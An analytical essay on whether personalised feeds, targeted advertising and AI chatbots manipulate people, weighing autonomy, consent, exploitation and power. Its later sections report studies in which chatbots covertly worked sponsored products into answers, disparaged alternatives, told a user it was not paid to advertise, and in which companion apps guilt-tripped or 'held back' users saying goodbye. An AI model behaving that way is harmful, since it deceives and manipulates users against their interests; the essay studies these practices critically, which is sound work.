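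Machine learning produces cases in between. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, training led a chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users, although nobody had told it to. Anna's app does something similar when it shows her frightening clips because they keep her awake. Nobody at the company knows this tactic exists, so nobody planned it or decided to conceal it. It therefore doesn't meet the requirement that the influence be intentionally hidden.

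One response is to drop intention from the definition. Carroll and colleagues report that legal definitions of manipulation in financial markets require intention in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They warn that a definition without intention may cover too much, even if it requires the influence to be covert, harmful and rewarded in training. A system that learns by trial and error will sometimes influence someone in this way once, while experimenting, and never do it again, which looks more like an accident than manipulation.

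We could instead look for the intention in the firm. The company behind Anna's app chose to maximise watching time and earns money from the result. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. A company that sets its software to hold people's attention by whatever works, and never checks what that is, fits this description. Klenk cites an admission of more than recklessness. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its creators had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology".

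This approach identifies someone to hold responsible, but being reckless about how software influences people is different from intending to hide the influence. Platforms do keep their ranking systems secret, but partly so that people who post can't game them. Klenk also thinks the link between what a company intends and what its software does to one user is weak. That link becomes much stronger once the company knows about the effect. If its analysts discovered why Anna stays up and the company left the feature running without telling her, it would be choosing both to influence her and to hide it.

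The third response defines intention by what a system does. Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would increase its reward in training. It may never act on that incentive, for instance because it has had too little data to discover the tactic. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for their systems.

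Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one of several precise definitions of intent. Under their definition, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better.

Hal Ashton, whose definition draws on criminal law, adds that the system must be able to observe the result and must foresee that its action will cause it. Both definitions are hard to apply to a recommender or a language model because an outsider can't easily tell what the system predicts.

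Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a related but more practical idea. They describe an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. To apply this to Anna's app, engineers could simulate a version of her that loses interest in frightening clips, retrain the system and see what it does. If it finds another way to keep her awake, the original tactic was not accidental. But the system would also adapt if Ben tired of recipes, so the test identifies systematic influence but does not show whether it is manipulative.

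A similar experiment could test whether an influence depends on being hidden. Suppose frightening clips add 20 minutes to the time that users like Anna spend on the app each night. The company tells a random half of them that it shows these clips because they tend to keep watching afterwards, and in that half the clips add only five minutes. Three quarters of the effect then depended on users not knowing why they were shown the clips. This figure would be rough, because the explanation might also have annoyed some users into leaving. But the test would work even if nobody had intended the effect. It would also show how a tactic could stay hidden without anyone hiding it. If people leave when they notice a tactic, training that rewards watching time will favour tactics they don't notice.

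Klenk's later work also takes the functional approach, replacing the manipulator's aim with the function of the influence. A subscription that is hard to cancel, for example, has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended. The difficulty is that unintended functions are very common. A snack company that keeps whichever recipe sells best may end up with crisps that people can't stop eating, without anyone having planned it. A purely functional argument that the feed is manipulative may also apply to the crisps.

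It seems best to use the functional tests to decide whether a tactic is manipulative, and the firm's knowledge or recklessness to decide who is to blame. This departs from Susser and colleagues' definition but fits their reason for including intention, which was to separate ordinary background influences, such as the weather, from meddling that people are entitled not to expect. A system that keeps adjusting itself to whatever works on Anna, for a company's profit, is much closer to meddling than to a background influence.

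### Knowing that a feed is personalised

Most users know that software chooses what they see, and the label on Anna's clips tells her so. The influence may still be hidden, depending on what she has to know about it. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be unaware that a system is operating at all, how it makes decisions or how its developers trained it, and that it is unclear which of these matter. Asking users doesn't settle whether the influence is hidden, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

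Sunstein raised the same problem with the frightening pictures that some governments require on cigarette packets. He asked whether a government would also have to disclose the psychological mechanism that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it would not, because people can work out roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. The influence would be hidden if that reasonable guess were wrong, for instance if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking.

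This is a sensible standard for feeds, because it doesn't require users to understand a model that its own engineers can't fully explain. Ben assumes he sees recipes because he likes them, and he is right. Anna may assume the same about the disease clips, but the app shows them because she finds it hard to stop watching. Knowing that the feed is personalised doesn't correct her mistake and may encourage it, because "Recommended for you" sounds like a judgement about what would suit her. Advertisements made to look like news articles rely on a similar mistake, and Susser and colleagues regard them as an especially clear case of online manipulation.

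By this standard, personalisation isn't in itself hidden influence, and a general notice that a feed is personalised doesn't make all the influence in it open. Whether an app's influence is hidden can vary between users, and between topics for the same user. For example, it might be open when the app recommends recipes but hidden when it recommends clips about disease.

Marianne's case remains a problem, because her guess about Twitter is broadly right and the feed still makes her more resentful than she wants to be. Carroll and colleagues say that people who are aware of an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Marianne doesn't agree to it, but she isn't being coerced, since she can close the app whenever she likes. Susser and colleagues would have to say that she has simply given in to bad reasons. Noggle's later account describes her better if she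 keeps scrolling against her own judgement, and it would classify her feed as manipulative even if Twitter explained every post.

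## What is wrong with shaping people's behaviour

Even Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, for instance when it is the only way to save someone's life. The claim that shaping people's behaviour is wrong therefore needs a separate argument. Critics have appealed to the loss of autonomy and of an open future, material harm, exploitation and unaccountable power.

Two invented cases help to separate these grounds. In one, Maya sets a goal in a fitness app of running three times a week. The app detects that she tends to run just after seeing that a friend has, so it holds back this news, all of it true, until the times when she usually gives up. It does this without telling her. She is soon running three times a week and is delighted. In the other case, a political campaign tries to keep 100,000 voters at home on election day by sending them messages disguised as posts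 by their neighbours and designed to exploit each reader's worries. The messages have no effect on anyone. Most people would object more to the campaign, although only the app changed anyone's behaviour.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices, from what to eat to whether to have children. The philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part-author of their own life. He said "part" because nobody chooses their parents, their first language or most of the options open to them.

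Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into two conditions. The competency condition requires the mental, social and emotional abilities to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Someone too drunk to understand a contract fails this condition. The authenticity condition requires that people could, on reflection, endorse their values and desires as their own. A smoker who carefully plans how to get the next cigarette while wishing they didn't want it meets the competency condition but fails the authenticity condition.

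They think it is enough that people could, if asked, give a rough account of their reasons and stand behind it, without having to examine every decision or put their feelings aside. They also take a relational view of autonomy, on which people learn from others how to deliberate and choose among options their society provides, so depending on other people is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

Hidden influence can undermine both conditions. Susser and colleagues don't consider it manipulative to show a doctor's contact details on a health website, where visitors are looking for such information. They do object to showing a psychiatrist's advertisements to people whom software has identified as possibly depressed, at the hours when those people are likely to feel worst. Those people can't take the timing into account when deciding whether to make an appointment, and they couldn't accurately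 explain why they made one.

On this view, losing money or health is secondary to losing control of one's own choices. People who can't govern their choices can't protect their interests either, so a law that only compensated overcharged customers would leave the underlying problem in place. Even a manipulator who gets someone to eat well and exercise does some harm, by making it harder for that person to understand their own motives. Susser and colleagues compare this to losing a lifelong bad habit overnight, which would make a person happy but might also leave them confused and suspicious.

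One objection is that nobody can tell whether a particular choice was autonomous. Susser and colleagues answer, as they do when defining manipulation, that we should judge the practice rather than the individual case. The complaint then concerns risk rather than harm done, which is reasonable enough, since we object to drunk driving without waiting for a crash. But how bad a risky practice is depends partly on how often it does harm, so evidence about its effects still matters.

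Another objection concerns the user who would have made the same choice anyway. It again relies on Scanlon's example: he doesn't want a decorator to choose his furniture, and feels more strongly still about his career. The example doesn't fully support the objection, because an advertisement for a sofa he had already settled on wouldn't replace his choice as a decorator would. He would lose something only if the hidden cue had influenced him, even though he would have chosen the same sofa without it, much as a pupil loses something by copying an answer they could have worked out. A record of the purchase doesn't show whether the cue influenced him.

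The third objection is that society shapes every choice. Girls hear that women are better suited to careers other than engineering or medicine, and this may affect their lives far more than any advertisement. Susser and colleagues reply that online manipulators target individuals, use information specific to them, and are easy to identify as the people who benefit. The point about specific information is weaker than they think, because much of what firms know about a person is inferred from data about similar people. Their point about who benefits is stronger, because a company can stop using a tactic immediately, which nobody can do with a stereotype. The company therefore has a duty to stop, though this doesn't show that its tactic takes away more autonomy than the stereotype does.

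Some critics go further and claim that people have little or no control over how these systems influence them. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* rejects this "control argument", citing evidence on how well targeted advertising works and on how people direct their attention. Susser and colleagues' complaint doesn't depend on the control argument, because it requires only that people don't know what is influencing them. Someone who could easily resist an influence may not try if they don't know it is there.

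### The right to the future tense

Zuboff's argument starts from the experience of making a promise. In *The right to the future tense*, a chapter of her 2019 book, she describes sitting down every day to finish the book because she has promised to. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make their futures by imagining something that doesn't exist yet and committing themselves to bringing it about.
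2. They can do this only if what happens next depends partly on their own will.
3. Firms that profit from guaranteed outcomes intervene to make it depend on the firms instead.
4. A basic human capacity becomes a formal right when something systematically threatens it.
5. People therefore now need a right to the future tense.

The fourth step comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argues that freedom of speech became a right only once societies had developed in ways that threatened it. Nobody has declared a right to breathe because breathing has not been threatened in the same way.

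It isn't clear from this whether prediction alone threatens the right. Elsewhere in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff calls uncertainty "the necessary habitat of the present tense", which suggests that a perfect forecast would itself take something away. But her own example counts against that, because a promise makes a person easier to predict. Her publisher could expect a book because she had freely committed herself to writing it. She also quotes Arendt, who called promises "islands of predictability".

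Suppose a company's model gives a 95% chance that a man will visit his mother on Sunday, and the company does nothing with the forecast. He has the same options and reasons as before. He goes because he loves her, which is also why the forecast was good. His situation would change only if somebody used the forecast, for example if an insurer raised his premium because he would be driving. A person can therefore be both predictable and free, although being predictable can expose them to others who would act on the prediction.

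The right is more plausible as protection against being acted on by others. Zuboff argues that autonomous judgement requires awareness, and that firms which secretly modify behaviour move control of the future from "I will" to "You will". That describes a car that won't start until its driver has paid, but it is a poor description of an advertisement that raises the chance of a click from 5% to 6%, since 94 people in 100 still don't click. Zuboff could reply that a small infringement is still an infringement, as stealing a pencil is still theft. But we would still need to know how much control each practice takes away, and "You will" makes the loss sound total in every case.

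She also cites two Cambridge researchers who built a scale of susceptibility to persuasion. They found that the ability to think ahead about consequences did most to help people resist, followed by commitment to a course of action. This supports her link between awareness and self-government, and suggests that people who have made themselves a promise, as she had, are among the hardest to influence.

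### The right to sanctuary

Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, describes home as partly a refuge, a place where people know and are known. Her right to sanctuary would protect such places. USQ's *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff* defines this right as a basic human right to be free of oppression and invasion. One of her examples is a man whose doorbell rings five times in an evening because strangers playing Pokémon Go want to catch a creature in his garden.

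Shoshana Zuboff doesn't think technology in the home has to be invasive. In *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense*, Skinner-Thompson recounts Zuboff's comparison of two kinds of smart home. Engineers at Georgia Tech designed the Aware Home in 2000 to monitor its residents for their own benefit and keep the information on their own computers. Google's Nest thermostat gives its owners only limited privacy, and those who want more lose some of its functions and security.

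In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar give a reason to think that being watched can wrong someone who never finds out. They imagine cutting some hair from a sleeping person to benefit others. The person never notices, but cutting their hair without consent is still wrong because it is their body. Benn and Lazar argue that people are similarly entitled to withdraw from others' gaze, and that they lose something if a company could piece together their whole life from its devices, even if it never does.

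People do buy these devices for themselves, but their guests and neighbours don't, and avoiding all such devices is becoming harder. The greater difficulty for the wrongness premise is that this right protects people against being watched, not against having their behaviour shaped. A thermostat that recorded everything and influenced nobody would violate it. Shaping behaviour is connected to the right only indirectly, because, as Benn and Lazar point out, firms that profit from targeted influence have a standing incentive to record more.

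### Benefits and divergent interests

Calo is more concerned about influence by someone whose interests differ from the target's than about influence itself. The maker of a navigation app and a driver both want the driver to arrive, but a casino profits when a gambler loses.

The interests of companies and users can also diverge over time within one kind of product. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) draws on the anthropologist Nick Seaver's history of recommender systems. Engineers first judged these systems by how accurately they predicted users' ratings. As the internet's business model changed and accuracy became harder to improve, companies began to judge them by how long they kept users' attention. Users may still assume that the recommendations reflect their tastes.

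Personalisation nevertheless has considerable benefits. Recommenders help people navigate far more material than anyone could search, and targeted advertising pays for services that people value. Benn and Lazar add that free services are especially useful to people who couldn't afford a fee. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, says people consistently tell the company that if they have to see advertisements, they want relevant ones. Susser and Grimaldi note that independent surveys cast doubt on this, and that people tend to be uncomfortable once they learn how targeting works, especially in politics.

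A critic whose objection rests on users' welfare has to weigh these benefits against the harms, and the balance will differ between users. Most people may gain a little while a few lose a great deal, as the earlier example of gambling suggests. A small conflict of interest also does not guarantee a small harm, as with the glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

### Can users consent?

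Users often cannot give informed agreement to all this, although companies argue that they accept it when they agree to the terms of service. Daily Maverick reports that academics in London analysed Nest's policies and found that someone who bought a single thermostat and joined its network of connected devices and apps would need to review nearly 1,000 contracts. At ten minutes each, that would take about four working weeks.

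Benn and Lazar argue that other people's consent can make a refusal pointless, even for someone who reads everything. A model may need full records from only a fifth of the population to draw inferences about the rest. Suppose 2,000 of a shop's 10,000 customers share their browsing histories, and the shop learns from them which habits suggest pregnancy. It can then apply the pattern to the other 8,000, using the few details that nobody can avoid revealing. A customer who refuses to share more gives up any reward for sharing and gains almost no privacy. The only effective refusal is to stay offline, and Benn and Lazar think too many people depend on the internet for this to be a reasonable choice. *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (Current Affairs, 2021) describes its writer's guilt about using Google's services, which the writer sees no way to escape while still taking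 part in society.

Benn and Lazar's assumption that consent carries no moral weight without a reasonable alternative is too strong, because a patient whose only hope is an operation can validly consent to it. A lack of alternatives seems to undermine consent mainly when the party asking for consent helped to remove the alternatives or takes unfair advantage of their absence. This may well be true of the largest platforms, but it isn't true of every app. Someone who can easily do without a video service is also in a different position from a pupil whose school requires Google Classroom.

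Hidden tactics create a further difficulty, because describing one may stop it from working. But people can agree to be kept in the dark within limits, as patients do when they join a drug trial without knowing whether they will get the real drug. Maya could tick a box that said "Use whatever gets me running, and don't tell me how." She would know the purpose and could withdraw at any time. Fewer people would probably agree to tactics meant to keep them on a service longer than they intended.

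### Exploitation

Benn and Lazar define exploitation as deliberately using a large advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to accept terms they would reject if the two sides were more equal. For example, a collector exploits an owner by buying an artwork cheaply when only the collector knows it is a masterpiece.

They deny that platforms generally exploit individual users in this way, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. A better comparison is a collector who buys the pieces of a valuable jigsaw from millions of people and then spends a fortune assembling it. Each piece has many duplicates, so giving each seller a free service in return doesn't look obviously unfair.

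The bargain looks worse for users as a group. Suppose the records of 100 million people earn a platform an extra $1 billion a year through better predictions. One person who withholds their records barely changes the predictions, and so has almost nothing to bargain with, but if everyone withheld theirs, the platform would lose the whole billion. Benn and Lazar argue that users acting together would demand a larger share of the money, and of the knowledge and control that come with the data. The companies encourage people to treat data as an individual choice, which makes collective bargaining less likely.

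It is hard to know what terms users would accept if they were organised. They might demand payment, or they might decide that free search and video were a good deal. Benn and Lazar can reply that users have never had the chance to decide, and that this is a reasonable complaint whatever they would have chosen.

### Power over individuals and populations

Benn and Lazar distinguish "interactional" objections, about what a company does to one person, from "structural" ones, about the distribution of power, knowledge and resources that results from billions of such dealings. They think critics have relied too heavily on interactional objections. They say most users have only a mild complaint, because a feed rarely changes any one person's behaviour much and choosing a different brand of soap does little harm. They make an exception for people whose view of the world has changed greatly because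 of what a platform showed them.

They call a campaign "stochastic manipulation" when each attempt to influence a person will probably fail but the campaign as a whole moves the group. They worry mainly that this lets a few people influence a whole population. They deny that it gravely wrongs individuals, arguing that an attempt with little chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is almost certain to work.

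I don't think low odds excuse that much. A firm that sends a million messages, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of manipulating its reader, expects to manipulate about 1,000 people, though it doesn't know which ones. If a factory's fumes will kill ten people in a large city, we wouldn't say it does those ten only a minor wrong just because each resident's risk is low. The structural complaint is good, but some individuals may have a serious complaint as well.

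Power can also be objectionable when nobody uses it. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will. For example, a slave is unfree even if a kind master never gives an order. Benn and Lazar describe "God View", an Uber display that showed the location of everyone using the service. The company's founder liked to turn it on as a party trick. On the republican view, passengers had reason to object even if nobody at Uber ever misused it.

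The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue, against Pettit, that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is, so power that nobody will use barely reduces it. Republicans reply that people who depend on a master's goodwill have to flatter him and avoid offending him. Businesses that depend on a platform's ranking behave rather like this. Ordinary viewers rarely do, because they don't know how their behaviour would affect their feed, so the republican case that they are less free rests more on the mere possibility of interference.

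Researchers can measure a firm's power even if the firm hasn't used it. The experiment that reordered Google's results showed what Google could do to a website, without showing that Google had done it. A firm that couldn't change anything even if it tried can't dominate anyone in this way. The republican objection therefore doesn't require the effect premise, but it does depend on what the firm is capable of.

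### Democratic self-government

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence on voters deserves a stronger response than hidden influence on shoppers, because elections are supposed to record what citizens have decided for themselves. In her 2022 article, Zuboff treats the issue as a question of who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. She thinks a few companies now hold these powers without any democratic mandate.

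A sceptic will answer that campaigns have always tried to sway voters, and that the experiments found small effects on political attitudes. Benn and Lazar say that targeted influence has "surely" played a significant part in recent political upheaval, a stronger claim than those experiments support. But they also describe a harm that can occur even if targeted influence doesn't work. People tend to think that others are more easily manipulated than they are. If citizens believe, even wrongly, that software controls their opponents, they have little reason to argue with them in good faith.

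If the belief in mass manipulation damages democracy, critics have a reason to be careful, because telling the public on weak evidence that it is being controlled adds to the damage. Consultancies also add to it when they try to win business by boasting that they control voters.

### Which wrongs depend on the size of the effect?

Susser and Grimaldi argue that many ethical concerns don't depend on whether a technology works as its makers promise. An advertisement that sells nothing may still irritate people, waste their time and make them distrust sellers. One study they cite found that political advertisements aimed at born-again Christians won support among them but lost even more among others who saw them. They also point out that researchers usually measure clicks and purchases, whereas a critic concerned with autonomy needs to know whether people realised they were being influenced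 and understood the purpose.

That is right, but "doesn't depend on whether it works" can mean several things. A hidden cue can reduce someone's autonomy without changing their decision, but only if it affects how they reach it. The table applies each ground to Maya's app and the failed campaign.

| Ground | Maya's app | Failed campaign | Must behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A slight harm at most | Only an attempt | No, but something must affect the decision |
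| Future tense | It helps her keep a commitment | Nobody's future changed | Yes |
| Sanctuary | Depends on the data it collects | Depends on the data it used | No |
| Welfare | She benefits | Some wasted time | Usually |
| Exploitation | None, if she would accept the terms on an equal footing | No exchange took place | No |
| Domination | Yes, if the company can change the goal unchecked | Little by the campaign, perhaps some by the platform | No, but the power to change it must exist |
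| Democratic harm | None | Yes, if it damages trust | No |

The campaign seems wrong mainly because of what it attempted. A burglar who finds every door locked has still done something wrong, and in Kant's terms, which Susser and colleagues borrow, the campaign treated voters merely as means. But the chance of success matters too. Someone who sticks pins in a doll to keep another person from voting has a bad intention but hardly wrongs that person. The campaign resembles the burglar if it had good evidence that its method worked, and is closer to the person with the doll if it simply believed a consultant's sales pitch. In either case, it lied by posing as the voters' neighbours. That would have been just as dishonest if everyone had received the same message, so personalisation accounts for only part of what was wrong.

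Maya's case is harder for Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulating people towards their own goals always does some harm. Their authenticity condition requires only that she could give a rough account of her reasons and endorse them, and she would say, truthfully, that she runs because she wants to be fit. If the company told her about the timing and she was happy for it to continue, it would be hard to find any remaining loss of autonomy, though their claim would look much stronger if she felt foolish and deleted the app. The company could easily find out how she would react by asking her at the start.

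The republican objection would apply even if Maya reacted cheerfully. She agreed to a goal, but the company controls the method and can use it for another purpose. If a protein powder company bought the app, it could use the same knowledge of when her resolve weakens to time its advertisements. She would have no way of noticing the change, because she never knew that the app used timing to influence her.

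## Chatbots and assistants that know their users

Maya's fitness app could only infer why she skipped a run, but she would probably tell a chatbot coach that she had slept badly or felt silly in running clothes. Critics of personalisation mostly had feeds and advertisements in mind, where software guesses what people are like from their clicks and chooses among things others have made. People tell a chatbot their needs and moods in their own words, and it writes its reply for the person asking. Some assistants can also carry out a choice, for instance by booking a room or buying a pair of shoes.

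The knowledge premise is therefore easier to defend for chatbots, because users type information that would otherwise have to be inferred from behaviour such as scrolling speed. How well the rest of the argument applies depends largely on who pays for the chatbot and what they are paying for.

### Which chatbots carry advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by late October it was offering them in 89 countries. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, compared the main services, using the companies' own pages as they stood on 6 December:

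| Service | Where advertisements appear | What can shape them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | The current chat and rough location; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and clicks on advertisements |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat; with personalisation on, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data |
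| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | In Google Search, and inside the AI answer itself in English in 12 countries | The search; with personalisation on, also the user's Google advertising profile |
| Meta AI | None in the chat | Chats shape advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| Amazon's Alexa | In shopping chats and conversations | The user's Amazon activity |
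| Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity | None | |

Meta's use of chatbot conversations is the closest to Zuboff's idea of surplus. People talk to Meta AI to get help, and the company uses what they say to choose the advertisements they see elsewhere. It leaves out topics it lists as sensitive, but it gives users no setting to turn this off for other topics.

OpenAI makes the most detailed promises about keeping advertising separate from answers. Its public Q&A, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter replies. By default, the model can't see the advertisement below its own answer. Advertisers get total views and clicks, but no conversations. OpenAI says it shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.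 People on the Free plan can refuse advertisements if they accept a lower message limit. Google separates the two less, because in some countries it places the advertisement inside the answer. Anthropic carries no advertisements in Claude and pledged in February 2026 to keep it that way.

Zoltan treats OpenAI's separation as a promise, since nobody outside the company can verify it. But outsiders could test part of it by asking the same thousand shopping questions on accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often the replies recommend firms that advertise. A clear difference would be strong evidence of a breach, though finding none would not rule out a bias that affected every account.

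The rule about sensitive conversations also has gaps. It depends on the subject of a chat, but someone asking about a holiday may reveal that they are desperate for money. OpenAI can also receive sensitive information through its measurement pixel, a small piece of tracking code that advertisers can put on their own websites. In a test of American telehealth sites, Zoltan's publication found that the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. The test doesn't establish that OpenAI used this information to target anyone.

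Companies also change their minds about advertising. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* reported that OpenAI was not then interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT, but advised readers to be sceptical because Google and Facebook had also started without them. OpenAI first tested advertisements 15 months later. Perplexity phased its advertisements out in late 2025, so a move towards advertising isn't inevitable, but Google is recruiting someone to bring advertisements to the Gemini app.

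### When the advertisement is part of the answer

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an imitation of ChatGPT to test what happens when advertisements are not separated from replies. As people chatted, the software inferred their age range, occupation, interests and personality. It then picked a relevant product from a list of 6,556 and told the model to work it subtly into the reply. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, and used it for about half an hour for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. The researchers randomly gave each participant a chatbot with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements, or one with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advertisement.

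Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. With GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the study, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without any, partly because some mistook product links for sources. One participant reported asking the chatbot if it was being paid to advertise and was told no, which would clearly be deception.

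The study gives much weaker evidence about people's choices, because it didn't measure purchases. Tang and Shin (2026) wrote in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, an article for general readers, that many participants felt the AI had affected their decisions. But that influence did not necessarily come from advertising. The 21 people who planned to follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life came from all the groups, including those without advertisements, and one of them wanted to try its tips for baking bread.

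The later e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues did measure choices, and its design separated the effect of a sponsored position from that of what the chatbot said. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were, averaged across people, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

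| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

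Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. Nearly all the effect came from giving the chatbot the goal of selling certain books. ChatGPT's ads, which appear in a box below the answer, are closer to the second row than to the third, although the experiment didn't test that format. So OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from answers probably matters more than any other fact about its advertising. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the company would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. If businesses ever get a place in the reply itself, the third row will be the better guide.

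The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives look worse. They added warnings to their descriptions of other books or described them briefly and flatly, while their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two tactics were stronger predictors of a shopper choosing a sponsored book than any kind of praise. Tailoring the pitch to the shopper also predicted this choice, but less strongly. The models adapted their tactics to each conversation, so these are correlations, and some shoppers may have been easier to persuade.

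This helps to answer whether influence is hidden when people know who is speaking but not who is paying. Susser and colleagues count an influence as open if a reasonable guess about it would be roughly right. Someone who sees a labelled box below an answer can guess that a company paid to appear there. But someone who reads a lukewarm description of a novel will assume it suits them badly, and in this experiment that guess would often have been wrong. A label on the sponsored book doesn't correct that guess, because the influence lies in what the chatbot says about the other books. The labelled version therefore still contained hidden influence, which may be why the labels didn't clearly reduce sales.

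After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. They kept the book about a third of the time, with no reliable difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, since the average book cost $7.40 and most people in every group preferred the dollar. They may have been easy to steer because they didn't much mind which book they got. Learning about the influence evidently put a minority off their choice. When the researchers explained the experiment and let people choose again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one keeper in seven, in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with only 1.2 points in the group that used the search page.

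### The intention economy

Cambridge researchers Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* that language models will create an intention economy, which they define as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East). Social media companies now sell the chance to catch someone's attention. In an intention economy, companies would draw out people's plans in conversation, forecast how those plans will develop, and sell the chance to influence them before people have made up their minds. The researchers worry that such tools could affect what people "want to want", a phrase they take from James Williams.

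Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March that she sometimes thinks about leaving her job. An ordinary advertising system might show her an ad for a training course in June, when she searches for one. In an intention economy, the training company could pay for the chatbot to bring up retraining in March, while she is still unsure whether she wants to leave.

An intention economy has the same kind of buyers as Zuboff's behavioural futures markets, businesses with a stake in what people do. But Zuboff's firms mostly infer their forecasts from traces that people don't know they are leaving, while in an intention economy people describe their half-formed plans in words. Buyers in a behavioural futures market are also supposed to want certainty, whereas buyers in an intention economy want uplift. On the measure of uncertainty used earlier, p × (1 − p), a woman with an even chance of leaving her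 job is as hard to predict as anyone can be, but she may also be the easiest to influence. The idea of an intention economy therefore avoids the main flaw in Zuboff's claim that firms intervene to make their forecasts more accurate.

It shares another weakness with her theory, in that the product it describes may not be for sale. ChatGPT's advertisers never receive a user's intentions. They buy a place below an answer, much as advertisers have long bought places on search pages, where a query such as "cheap flights to Rome" already states an intention. But a search engine mostly responds to plans, while a chatbot helps people form them, and OpenAI uses this as a selling point. In its August announcement, under the heading "Where decisions take shape", it tells advertisers that people explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT, which can help them frame a decision and set criteria for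 it. The company also says that advertising has no influence on that help. If so, OpenAI sells ad space next to conversations in which people form intentions, but it doesn't sell the intentions or any influence over how ChatGPT helps form them.

Researchers are working out how a more direct market might operate. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) mentions a growing literature on auctions for advertising in language models, including auctions over individual tokens, the word fragments that make up a reply. It adds that click prediction normally relies on large logs of past behaviour, which don't exist for advertisements written into replies. A firm would have to run such advertisements for a while before it could predict their effects as well as it predicts clicks in a feed.

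Chaudhary and Penn base their warning on technical papers and critical writing, which are reasonable evidence of what companies are trying to build but not of how well it would work. Penn himself says the developments are not necessarily bad, according to SciTechDaily. The phrase "intention economy" originally meant nearly the opposite. Huge's *From Attention to Intention Economy* notes that Doc Searls coined it in 2006 for a marketplace driven by customers. If the woman's assistant told several colleges what she was looking for and let them compete for her, the same information would benefit her.

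### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant, and some put pressure on users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

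| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Did the app carry advertisements? |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Most often the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or implied that it would suffer if they went. About one manipulative reply in eight used the language of physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. The conversations were short and the software started each one afresh, so the apps had almost no information about the user. Their tactics relied on the user trying to leave, which every user does, and did not require a profile.

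Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of recorded conversations with Flourish, with an older chatbot called Cleverbot, and with a companion used in an earlier study of loneliness. People who had chatted for longer were more likely to do so. If users of the other five apps in the table say goodbye about as often, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations.

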